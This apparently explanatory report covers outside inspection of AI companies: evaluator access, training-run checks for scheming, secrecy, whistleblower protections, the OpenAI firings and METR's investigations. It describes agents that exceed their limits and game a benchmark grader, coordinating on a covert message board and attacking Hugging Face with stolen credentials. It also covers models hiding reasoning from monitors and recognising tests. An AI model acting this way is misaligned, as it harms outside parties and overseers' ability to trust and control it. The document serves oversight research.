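Apollo Research therefore wants evaluators to have access to activations as a minimum, along with the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning and versions with fewer safeguards. It also wants them to be able to suppress a model's awareness of being tested by adjusting its activations, as some developers can. Apollo thinks outside evaluators should get whatever access the company's own testers had, unless the company can show that they don't need it. Its position goes further than that of Charnock and colleagues, who reserve full access to activations for AL3.

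Black-box tests underestimated o3's misbehaviour but were still useful, because the model misbehaved often enough for testers to notice. Editing a model's reasoning may also affect its behaviour for reasons unrelated to whether it recognises a test. A more capable model might recognise nearly every test and behave perfectly in all of them. Inspectors would then learn almost nothing from asking more black-box questions.

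### Looking back through the training run

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes that outsiders examine the later stages of training, when developers shape a model's behaviour. The main aim is to detect scheming, in which a model pursues its own goals while hiding this from its developers. Apollo argues that a scheming model can escape detection only if it chooses its moments well and its reasoning is hard to follow. An earlier checkpoint might choose its moments badly or reason in a way that is easier to follow, so examining it could reveal scheming that the finished model hides.

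In a checkpoint evaluation, the evaluator could test several checkpoints from the training run. She can send the developer a fixed set of tests to run, or query the checkpoints herself, which is more useful because she can follow up on anything strange. In a data inspection, she could examine the training examples, the tasks the model practised on and the rewards it received. The inspection can show whether training rewarded deception, which tests of a checkpoint can't establish.

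In a process review, an inspector reads a record of what staff noticed during the run and how they responded. Suppose staff see alarming passages in the model's reasoning and add training examples with nicer reasoning. The passages disappear, and staff do the same whenever new ones appear. They may have unintentionally trained the model to hide its reasoning, and the final model will show no sign of a problem.

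Apollo says it is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to detect during training, and that it isn't clear how to test for a real schemer because no one has yet seen one emerge. As with embedded evaluation, it hopes to do this work itself. One advantage of the assessments is that evaluators could do them during training, without delaying the release.

To build trust, Apollo suggests starting with an old training run, or with only the data used between two checkpoints that behave very differently. Both are sensible ways to develop the methods, but a company could easily stage such an inspection if it chose the run. A process review has the same weakness if staff can leave an embarrassing decision out of the record.

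### Why companies hesitate

In 2023 Meta gave its model LLaMA to approved outside researchers, and the weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have taken research secrets from at least two frontier developers. An evaluator who can see a model's word probabilities can work out some details of its design, and one who works for several companies might unintentionally carry ideas between them.

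Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, rated the dangers of each type of access for RUSI, a British defence think tank. They drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, and Google funded the project. A "high" rating means that the access is a main route for the attack, which would be much harder without it. These are some of their ratings (a dash means "not applicable"):

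| Access | Theft of the model | Rebuilding its abilities | Tampering with it | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | Medium | Low | – | Low |
| Reading the internals | High | Medium | – | High |
| Changing the internals | Medium | – | High | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | High |
| Test data and results | – | Medium | Low | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |

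Hurel and colleagues conclude that access that allows changes to a model's internals is the most dangerous kind overall, and that even black-box access carries some risk. For example, a competitor could train its own model on many of that model's answers. They describe their ratings as indicative, and some of the threats are hypothetical.

Stolen passwords and accounts that stay open after an evaluation make nearly every type of access more dangerous. A company can address these risks by requiring hardware security keys and making accounts expire automatically. These measures barely inconvenience the inspector and don't reduce what she can learn.

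Evaluators can also protect what they learn. METR gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers evaluating it can see its answers. New staff practise deflecting awkward questions in mock conversations, and METR logs slips and near misses. These are serious precautions, but METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026, so a company can reasonably ask what would happen if an evaluator's defences failed.

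### Managed access, from chemical plants to AI companies

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, has rules for inspecting places that contain legitimate secrets. A country that suspects another of a violation can request a challenge inspection of any site. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and restrict inspectors to a random selection of buildings. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that nothing it has hidden breaks the treaty.

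Each protection leaves the inspectors less certain. If they can enter only 10 of 100 rooms, chosen at random, and one room contains a weapons laboratory, they have a 10 per cent chance of finding it. The host may also limit the analysis of samples to whether they contain chemicals on the treaty's lists. This keeps a company's recipes secret, but it would miss any weapon not on the lists, which didn't include the Novichok nerve agents until 2020. No country requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so nobody knows how well these rules would work against a determined cheat.

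An AI company might similarly refuse to show its training code because the code contains a valuable new method. If the inspector only wants to know whether the run exceeded an agreed size, she could instead accept records of chip use and compare them with electricity meter readings. The right to withhold information in OpenAI's November 2026 agreements would amount to managed access only if the company had to offer such a substitute. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without adequate justification.

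How a company should protect a secret depends partly on how much information the secret contains. Apollo Research distinguishes diffuse secrets, such as training data, which are valuable only in bulk, from concentrated ones, such as a new training method, which someone could explain in a few sentences.

For diffuse secrets, the company can have evaluators work on its own machines and limit how fast data can leave them. A model with a trillion weights, at 16 bits each, takes up 2 terabytes. If the limit is 10 kilobytes a second, an evaluator could receive several pages of text every second but would need more than six years to copy the weights. However, because the company controls the machine, it could watch her work or give her the wrong model. She needs to check the model's fingerprint to make sure it is the right one.

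In a secure room on the company's premises, an inspector can read code and documents but can't take copies away. This prevents bulk theft, though she will still remember what she has read. She can't use her own tools, and may be unable to show a puzzling result to a colleague who could explain it. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, prefer on-site work to remote access for security reasons, though they expect governments to resist letting foreign evaluators in.

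Concentrated secrets are safest when only a few vetted people can see them. In company mergers, a "clean team" can see a rival's confidential information but takes no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. AI auditors could work under similar rules, with non-disclosure agreements and penalties for leaks. But the fewer people who see the evidence, the greater the chance that none of them has the expertise to spot a problem. A company that can reject evaluators on security grounds might also use that power to exclude the toughest ones.

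A company that doesn't want to share its data can run an evaluator's queries itself. The evaluator might send instructions for an AI model to score every training example for signs of deception, and receive only the scores. This reveals very little of the data, but she can't tell whether a high score reflects real deception or a badly written instruction. Apollo suggests also returning the highest-scoring examples, or those on which different scoring models disagree. She still has to trust that the company ran her query on all the data.

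Privacy-preserving computation could reduce the need for that trust. A secure enclave is a protected part of a chip in which code can run without the machine's owner seeing or altering it. Homomorphic encryption allows calculations on data without decrypting it, and a zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In March 2025, Tlaie and Farrell considered enclaves the most promising for protecting a model during an evaluation, but didn't know whether enclaves could handle models with billions of weights. They thought homomorphic encryption was far from ready for modern language models. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried enclaves with the nonprofit OpenMined, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

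These methods make it harder to cheat on the question an evaluator asks, but they don't tell her what else to ask.

Finally, evaluators can see the evidence but publish only their conclusions. This protects the company's secrets from everyone else. Apollo gives the example of an evaluator reporting that no checkpoint was deceiving its trainers to pursue a dangerous goal. Readers can't check the reasoning, so they have to trust that the evaluator is competent and independent and that the company didn't edit the report. Brundage and colleagues would send the full version to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators.

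### Secrets on both sides

Evaluators have secrets to protect too. A company that knows exactly what is in a test can train its model to pass without making the model any safer. Tests about cybersecurity or weapons may also contain dangerous information.

Bucknall and colleagues define the conflict using sets. Let P be the information that one side wants to keep private, and R the information that it needs from the other. The two sides have a mutual privacy problem if both of these sets contain something:

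P(developer) ∩ R(evaluator)

P(evaluator) ∩ R(developer)

For example, the evaluator needs to inspect the model's internals, which the developer wants to protect. The developer needs assurance that the evaluator is handling the model safely, and may want to watch the tests for that reason.

A company that knows a test in detail can cheat on it. Software in some Volkswagen cars recognised an official emissions test from the car's speed, the steering wheel's position, the length of the journey and the air pressure, and controlled pollution properly only during the test. An AI developer wouldn't need software like this, because it usually knows when an evaluation is happening and controls the model throughout.

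Most evaluations run on the developer's own servers, where the developer could record the questions. Some companies promise certain customers that they won't keep data, but Bucknall and colleagues say it isn't clear whether evaluators get this promise or could verify it. The organisers of the ARC-AGI benchmark, a set of reasoning puzzles, tested OpenAI's o3 on a "semi-private" set of questions and kept their fully private set off the company's servers.

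Keeping test methods secret from developers can also weaken the tests. Anthropic once said that it could have helped METR find more worrying behaviour in a model if it had known more about METR's methods. Bucknall and colleagues accept that developers often know best how to test their models, but would rather tell evaluators more about the model than tell developers more about the tests. Evaluators may then waste time rediscovering things the company already knows.

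A neutral intermediary could hold both the model and the tests and tell each side only what it needs to know, if both sides could agree on whom to trust. Enclaves might eventually serve the same purpose, but the early demonstration that Bucknall and colleagues describe could run only standard benchmarks and revealed the model's design to the evaluator. An evaluator can hide some tests from the company by running them through an ordinary customer account, but not when only the company's staff can use the model.

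## Employees as a source: interviews and whistleblowers

An inspector with access to every file at an AI company might still spend months reading the wrong ones. Employees can tell her which records matter, what their colleagues left out of them, and which rules everyone ignores. For example, a company's policy might require two engineers to approve any change to a model's safeguards, while the whole team knows that the second engineer approves every change without reviewing it.

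OpenAI may have left employees' warnings out of its official account of the break-in at Hugging Face. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter from twenty House Democrats. Citing the New York Times, they wrote that two OpenAI employees had warned executives months earlier that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. OpenAI's 31 August reply to an earlier letter about the break-in did not mention these warnings, according to the lawmakers.

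### Why insiders can be wrong

Most employees know only part of what their company does. A technician who replaces chips can't tell what the chips were computing, and a researcher may never have heard of another team's project. Staff may also be loyal to their colleagues or own shares that would lose value after a bad report. A fired employee has less reason to protect the company but may exaggerate out of anger.

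The defectors Vladimir Pasechnik and Hussein Kamel exposed real weapons programmes, but another insider gave false information about Iraq. An engineer codenamed Curveball told German intelligence that he had worked on mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The United States used his story in its case for the 2003 invasion, although its intelligence agencies had never questioned him. He later admitted that he had made it up.

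An inspector should therefore use what an employee says as a guide to where the evidence is. If an engineer says that his team switched off a monitoring tool in March because it raised too many false alarms, the inspector can ask for the tool's output for that month. A gap in the data would support his account even if he has a grudge against his boss.

### How to interview

The inspector picks interviewees from a staff list, which she can check against payroll records and the code repository. She needs to interview people of several ranks, because a director knows why the company made a decision and a junior engineer knows whether anyone carried it out.

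No manager, minder or company lawyer should sit in on an interview. The company's lawyer represents the company, so an employee who wants legal advice should be able to bring their own lawyer. AI companies can monitor their staff electronically, so inspectors shouldn't arrange interviews through the company's calendar or keep notes on its laptops.

Separate interviews work best when inspectors hold them before employees can compare answers. Coached witnesses tend to agree on the main story but struggle with details they did not rehearse, such as who first noticed an alarm and what that person did next. Honest witnesses also disagree about details, so a contradiction is a reason to check the logs but does not prove that anyone lied. Baker and colleagues suggest that better lie-detection technology might help one day, but warn that governments could abuse it.

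An inspector can best protect an employee who reveals something by interviewing everybody. If she speaks to only three people and the company later learns that one of them talked, each is an obvious suspect. Interviewing all 300 people in a research division would leave the company with 300 suspects. At half an hour each, the interviews would take 150 hours, or about a week for a team of five. They should all be the same length, so that nobody attracts attention by staying longer.

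### Private interviews in Iraq

United Nations inspectors tried to use several of these rules in Iraq in 2002 and 2003. During the 1990s, Iraqi officials had sat in on interviews and interrupted them, and some witnesses were clearly intimidated. In November 2002 the Security Council gave the inspectors the right to interview anyone in private, wherever the inspectors chose, and to take people and their families out of the country.

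The inspectors first needed the names of people to interview. Iraq listed about 400 people who had worked on its chemical, biological and missile programmes. The inspectors already knew of more than 3,500 from earlier interviews and documents, so they could see how incomplete the list was. An inspector at an AI company would rarely have such a good list of her own to check the company's against.

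By late January 2003, UNMOVIC, the UN body inspecting Iraq for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, had asked 11 people for private interviews. All of them either refused to speak without an Iraqi official present or insisted on meeting at the government's monitoring directorate. Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, suggested that they might want a witness to prove they had said nothing the authorities disliked. He also objected to interviewees taping the conversation, since a recording could likewise show the authorities what they had said.

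Three people who had refused to be interviewed on UNMOVIC's terms accepted just before Blix held talks in Baghdad on 8 and 9 February, and he found their interviews informative. By 7 March UNMOVIC had asked 38 people for interviews and 10 had accepted its terms, 7 of them in the previous week. The acceptances came in bursts when Iraq most needed to look cooperative, which suggests that the government was deciding who would talk.

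Blix doubted that any interview inside Iraq could be free of pressure and planned to hold some abroad, but the inspectors left before the invasion without doing so. Moving a witness abroad would not have protected relatives who stayed behind. In February, US Secretary of State Colin Powell told the Security Council that Iraq had made its scientists sign papers acknowledging that they could be executed for revealing information. Much else in that speech proved false, but scientists in Saddam Hussein's Iraq had reason to be afraid whether or not they had signed such papers.

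The refusals were weak evidence that Iraq was hiding weapons, though many outsiders took them as a sign that it was. The scientists feared punishment whether or not the weapons existed. If 75 per cent of scientists would refuse a private interview when their government had secret weapons, and 70 per cent would refuse when it didn't, a refusal multiplies the odds that the weapons exist by only 0.75 / 0.70, or about 1.07.

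An AI company's employees risk dismissal rather than execution, but they too might want a witness who can confirm that they revealed no secrets. The company could remove the need for one by promising in writing, before the interviews, that it will not treat any answer to an inspector's question as a breach of confidentiality. A company's refusal to make that promise would be more informative to the inspector than a nervous engineer's refusal to meet her.

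### Channels for people who come forward

In an interview, the inspector chooses the time and the questions. A whistleblower channel, such as a hotline or a secure website, lets employees report problems she hasn't thought to ask about, including those that arise between her visits. But only employees willing to take a risk will use it, and the details in a report can reveal who wrote it if few people knew them.

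A whistleblowing channel that receives no reports is weak evidence that all is well, because staff may not know about it or trust it. An inspector can ask in interviews whether they do. Some inquiries have no confidential channel. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* relays a Washington Post report that the 2024 investigation into OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave employees no way to share information confidentially with the investigators.

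Protection schemes forbid employers to punish people for reporting, and may compensate those who are punished anyway. Reward schemes pay people who report. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects in large cases. The False Claims Act lets a person sue on the government's behalf over fraud against it and keep a share of the money recovered.

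There is some evidence that rewards encourage employees to expose fraud. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the cases in health care, where whistleblowers can often seek rewards under the False Claims Act because the government pays many of the bills, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

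A whistleblower reward would have to be large to tempt an AI researcher. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recall in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI in 2024, because he wouldn't sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it. The company backed down after press coverage. California's AI safety law allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, so a reward of 30 per cent of the fine would be at most $300,000 per violation.

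### What the law gives AI employees

The United States has no general law protecting whistleblowers in private companies. Federal protections mostly cover reports of specific kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud, and many of the dangers that worry AI researchers aren't illegal. The table compares the main federal proposal with the laws of California and the European Union.

| Law | Whom it protects | What they can report | Status |
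|---|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US federal) | Current and former employees and contractors | Security weaknesses, breaches of federal law, and failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger | Still a bill in November 2026 |
| SB 53 (California) | Employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | Breaches of the act, and specific and substantial dangers arising from a catastrophic risk | In force since January 2026 |
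| Whistleblower Directive and AI Act (EU) | Employees, contractors, former staff and job applicants | Breaches of the AI Act | Directive covers such breaches from August 2026 |

The federal bill has made little progress since Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025. He and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Grassley's bill offers no rewards and that he tried to speed it through the Senate in late September. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in January.

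California's SB 53 is narrower than its reputation suggests. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments reduced the number of people it protects. An engineer outside the safety teams who sees something dangerous has to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which covers reports of illegal conduct. SB 53 also sets a high threshold for "catastrophic" harm, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. But it requires the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

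A federal law could replace California's. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on AI safety, would have put California's frontier safety rules under federal control. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that a revised outline from 19 November would generally let states enforce laws that are at least as protective.

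In the EU, if an employee shows that he reported a breach and then suffered harm, the employer must prove that it acted for another reason. The burden of proof matters because a company can nearly always offer another reason. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a risky product launch. OpenAI said that she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies, and that her departure was unrelated to her objections. Under SB 53, once the employee has shown that reporting contributed to the punishment, the employer also bears a heavy burden of proof.

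Under these laws, an employee who tells an outside evaluator the truth may have less legal protection than one who reports to a regulator. SB 53 protects reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company. The European directive protects reports through internal channels and to public authorities, and protects going public only under certain conditions. Most of the outsiders who inspect AI companies work for private organisations such as METR, which neither law lists as recipients of protected reports.

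### The OpenAI dismissals

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them said the company had objected to their dealings with outside evaluators. The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* gives the fullest account.

Balesni and Korbak had argued that developers should preserve the chain of thought so that people can keep monitoring how models reason. Over the summer, Balesni worked on a proposal for companies to avoid designs that would hide the chain of thought. He says that OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, and that he removed company secrets from the proposal before sharing it with Greenblatt. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. METR had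 hired Greenblatt to help, and Korbak communicated with him on OpenAI's internal messaging system and on Signal, an encrypted app.

On 1 September the news site The Information claimed that OpenAI's model Astra used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with him to delete messages automatically. A week later OpenAI summoned all three to separate meetings at the same hour and fired them.

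Korbak says OpenAI told him it fired him because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces. Balesni says he heard that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations.

OpenAI told Wang she was fired for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she had once needed access to the email for work, had asked the company to remove that access, and had opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it. An OpenAI spokeswoman later told The Wall Street Journal that the access itself wasn't the problem.

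OpenAI denies firing anyone for raising safety concerns. It says all three broke clear policies on sensitive information, and that its investigation found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what they described in a public letter. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) also reports the company's claim that each had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside group. OpenAI says Signal was not an approved app, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals.

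The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI, and Greenblatt denies leaking any to The Information. OpenAI hasn't publicly said what information they mishandled or who received it. The fact that messages were deleted doesn't show whether they contained confidential information. It also isn't known whether OpenAI would have treated a less outspoken employee the same way. Even Balesni allows for an innocent explanation. *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, in The Hans India, quotes him as partly wishing that it was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep".

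The twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They wanted answers by 13 November.

### Why the case may silence others

OpenAI's other employees can't see the evidence either. They know that three colleagues who worked closely with outsiders lost their jobs after security officers examined their phones. Even an employee who thinks OpenAI is probably telling the truth might decide that talking to an evaluator isn't worth the risk, particularly without knowing which rule the three broke.

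Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. CNBC (2026) quotes Balesni as saying they also worried about searches of their phones. Both men are parties to the dispute, and no one has surveyed the staff, so the extent of these fears is unknown.

OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the researchers' recommendations, including open dialogue with outside safety groups. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, points out that the company would have said this whether or not it agreed. He thinks it needs to show that its critics can keep their jobs, which would be harder than issuing a statement.

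Clear rules would also help. The researchers asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside organisations, so that nobody has to guess. Anthropic has told its staff to share information with METR except in certain categories, such as the design of its models. An employee can follow that rule without asking a lawyer. OpenAI's November agreement with Apollo Research instead bars Apollo from publishing what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently.

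### How far a host can silence its staff

Interviews and hotlines need no new chips or trusted data centres, so inspectors could start using them almost at once. Scher and Thiergart think these methods are likely to be effective and can test a wide range of claims. Baker and colleagues say they could be the most readily available methods, but that their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

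The formula for sampling chips, applied to people, shows why both of these matter. If n people know about a violation and each independently has a probability q of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is

P(report) = 1 − (1 − q)^n

With 200 people and a 1 per cent chance of each reporting, the probability of at least one report is 87 per cent. It falls to 18 per cent if the host needs only 20 people for the secret work, or if it keeps all 200 but frightens them enough to cut each person's chance to 0.1 per cent. Reports aren't really independent, because one well-publicised dismissal can frighten everyone at once. If a dismissal lowered each person's chance from 1 per cent to 0.3 per cent, the probability of at least one report from the 200 would fall from 87 per cent to 45 per cent.

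A company can fire and sue employees but can't imprison them, and a dismissed researcher can often find work at a rival or an evaluator. METR has since hired Greenblatt. A government can choose staff for their loyalty, watch them at home and threaten their families, and its employees can't rely on domestic law to protect them from it.

Baker and colleagues treat state suppression of whistleblowers as a problem that an international agreement would have to solve. They propose programmes that encourage staff to report violations and reward them for doing so, but keep the reports confidential and narrow in scope. If employees report only breaches of the agreement and not other state secrets, a government has less reason to treat every whistleblower as a spy. Confidentiality makes it harder for the government to find out who spoke. This would work better if inspectors also routinely interviewed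 all employees, since whistleblowers could then make their reports in interviews that were mandatory for everyone. Whistleblowers and their families would still need somewhere safe to go if the government identified them.

Even these protections would achieve little if the host shared the secret with only a few loyal people. Keeping the group that small has been difficult because a large training run takes many engineers, but it will become easier if AI agents can do more of the work.

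## Short investigations inside AI companies

Outside researchers have carried out a few short investigations of AI companies, using model tests, company records and staff interviews. These cases show how much outsiders can learn in days or weeks, and how much that depends on the evidence the company provides. Every company took part voluntarily, so the cases don't show what would happen if a company tried to cheat.

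### Could agents go rogue inside four companies?

In early 2026 METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. It examined whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission, and how hard such a deployment would be to stop. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the four weeks from 16 February to 16 March.

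Each company let METR test its most capable internal models and read their raw chain of thought. It also told METR how its staff used and monitored AI, and how fast its models were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company and agreed with the company on which confidential facts could be made public. It then published a single report on all four.

METR organised the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It tested the agents' abilities using six benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and eight open-ended challenges. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), one challenge was to hack METR's own infrastructure and another was to work out how to mimic sunlight. Agents could finish some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided progress was easy to check. They were significantly weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

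To assess the agents' motives, METR collected incidents from the companies' safety reports, their private disclosures and its own tests. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* puts the number at 44. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or to look as if they had. METR knew of no agent that had taken extreme action to gain lasting power outside artificial scenarios.

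METR assessed opportunity partly from what the companies told it about their monitoring. It also measured how well models performed on four benchmarks without writing out their reasoning. The most advanced models needed written reasoning for hard tasks, so a monitor reading that reasoning would probably detect an agent planning something harmful.

METR concluded that agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active company investigation or kept one running if the company prioritized shutting it down. METR expected this to change within months and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

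The evidence is strongest on what the agents could do, because METR tested the models itself. It is weaker on incidents inside the companies, because METR could learn of an unpublished incident only if the company reported it.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR calls an improvement on earlier arrangements. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response. But the companies could remove or anonymise any confidential information about themselves, and METR told readers about a removal only if it thought the missing information was highly relevant to its conclusions.

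Any company could also withdraw without explanation before it approved the use of its information, so readers can't know whether a fifth company joined, received an alarming private report and left. METR avoided inviting comparisons between the four companies that stayed. Its conclusion is about the industry as a whole, so readers can't use it to tell which companies are more careful.

### Checking a company's own argument

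An outsider can also start from the company's own written case. Anthropic publishes risk reports, which set out the dangers it sees in its models and how serious it thinks they are. METR published five reviews of these reports between October 2025 and November 2026. The first two covered reports on sabotage by AI models. The other three each covered a single section of a report, two on the risks of automating AI research and one on misalignment in high-stakes settings.

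Reviewing a written case is a good way to find gaps in its reasoning. If a company argues that its monitoring would catch a model stealing its own weights, for example, a reviewer can ask how often the monitoring works and how staff measured this. But a company could leave out an awkward incident and still write a coherent report. A review of one section also shouldn't reassure anyone about the others.

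Reviews can go out of date quickly. METR's two reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 report appeared on 20 October and 5 November. By then METR had already published an evaluation of a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5.

Brundage writes in *The Launch of AVERI* that his AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) planned some pilot audits but doesn't aim to become a regular auditor. Its goal is to go "from 0 to 1 rather than 1 to 100". Such a pilot can show that an audit is practical, but its results would be weaker evidence about the industry as a whole, because a company that volunteers to go first probably has less to hide than most.

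METR staff have also spent three weeks at a time inside Anthropic and OpenAI, testing the systems that monitor the companies' own agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes the stay at Anthropic in March 2026 as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems.

### What happened at Hugging Face

The best-documented short investigation followed the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. On 7 July OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the models ran with reduced safeguards and that an unreleased research model was mainly responsible for what followed.

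ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of its target programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw. Agents given impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they found they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages. On 8 July one of them started what became the main message board.

The agents soon worked out how to calculate the flags, but they believed that a grader would read their transcripts (the records of their reasoning and actions) and reject any flag they had obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI was not using such a grader, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. Instead, hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face to look for clues about how the grading worked.

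Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July. The Decoder reports that OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models were responsible. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

### Six days at OpenAI

The investigators were three outsiders, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. On 29 July, they and OpenAI agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what the agents did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether ExploitGym had contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question and set the period the investigation would cover, 26 June to 13 July.

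METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) confirms that the team spent six days on site, as widely reported. The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited the team back twice because its evidence was incomplete.

| Visit | Main evidence | What the team could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 280 transcripts, and the full message board late on the last day | Nothing with confidence |
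| 5–6 August | The same transcripts and message board | How the agents organised themselves, but most of the attack was missing from the transcripts |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts in total | A nearly complete account of the main message board |

OpenAI had chosen the first transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. To check how much these covered, the investigators picked random messages from the board and tried to find the agents that had written them. They could trace only 3 of 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts contained about 30 per cent of the relevant activity.

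The investigators had asked for broader data on 3 August, but OpenAI said it would take too long to assemble. They used the data they had and wrote in their second draft that they might be missing important events. OpenAI then collected a larger set. This time the investigators traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them, and found the likely author of another six. If the transcripts had covered the author of each message in only 95 per cent of cases, the chance of tracing at least 99 of the 100 would have been about 4 per cent.

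This check compares two of the host's records, so inspectors could use it in many other investigations. It is weaker when the host supplies both records. OpenAI could have removed some messages along with the transcripts of the agents that wrote them, and the remaining records would still have matched. The investigators saw no sign of this, and OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted.

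The team found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. The team reconstructed these from about 1.2 million entries, most of which were fragments of files. The often-quoted figure of 700 attackers is less certain because it comes from an AI model's judgement of which transcripts showed an agent taking part.

The investigators also corrected OpenAI's explanation of the attack. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had said in July that its agents broke in to steal the test's solutions. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the grader worked. Many of the agents had already concluded that their tasks were impossible, so they had little use for a stolen solution. Hiding the answers wouldn't stop agents that were trying to fool the grader.

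Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined anyway. The team found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that tried to do so.

### When AI agents read the evidence

Most of the transcripts were extremely long, often many millions of tokens. Even at one million tokens each, 1,300 transcripts would contain about a billion words, which would take one person more than 30 years of full-time work to read at 250 words a minute. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model.

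They had these agents search every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or tampering with records. Other agents followed up on the results and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators read selected passages themselves and checked what they could. OpenAI supplied about $400,000 worth of computing credits and eventually let them process 400 million tokens a minute, ten times the initial limit.

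The AI readers made mistakes that the team didn't notice for some time. One missed a large amount of data when drawing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking description. The AI reader's summary did not make clear that the submission was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second AI reader to review the case, it suggested that the first had made the behaviour sound too worrying, because other agents had approved it.

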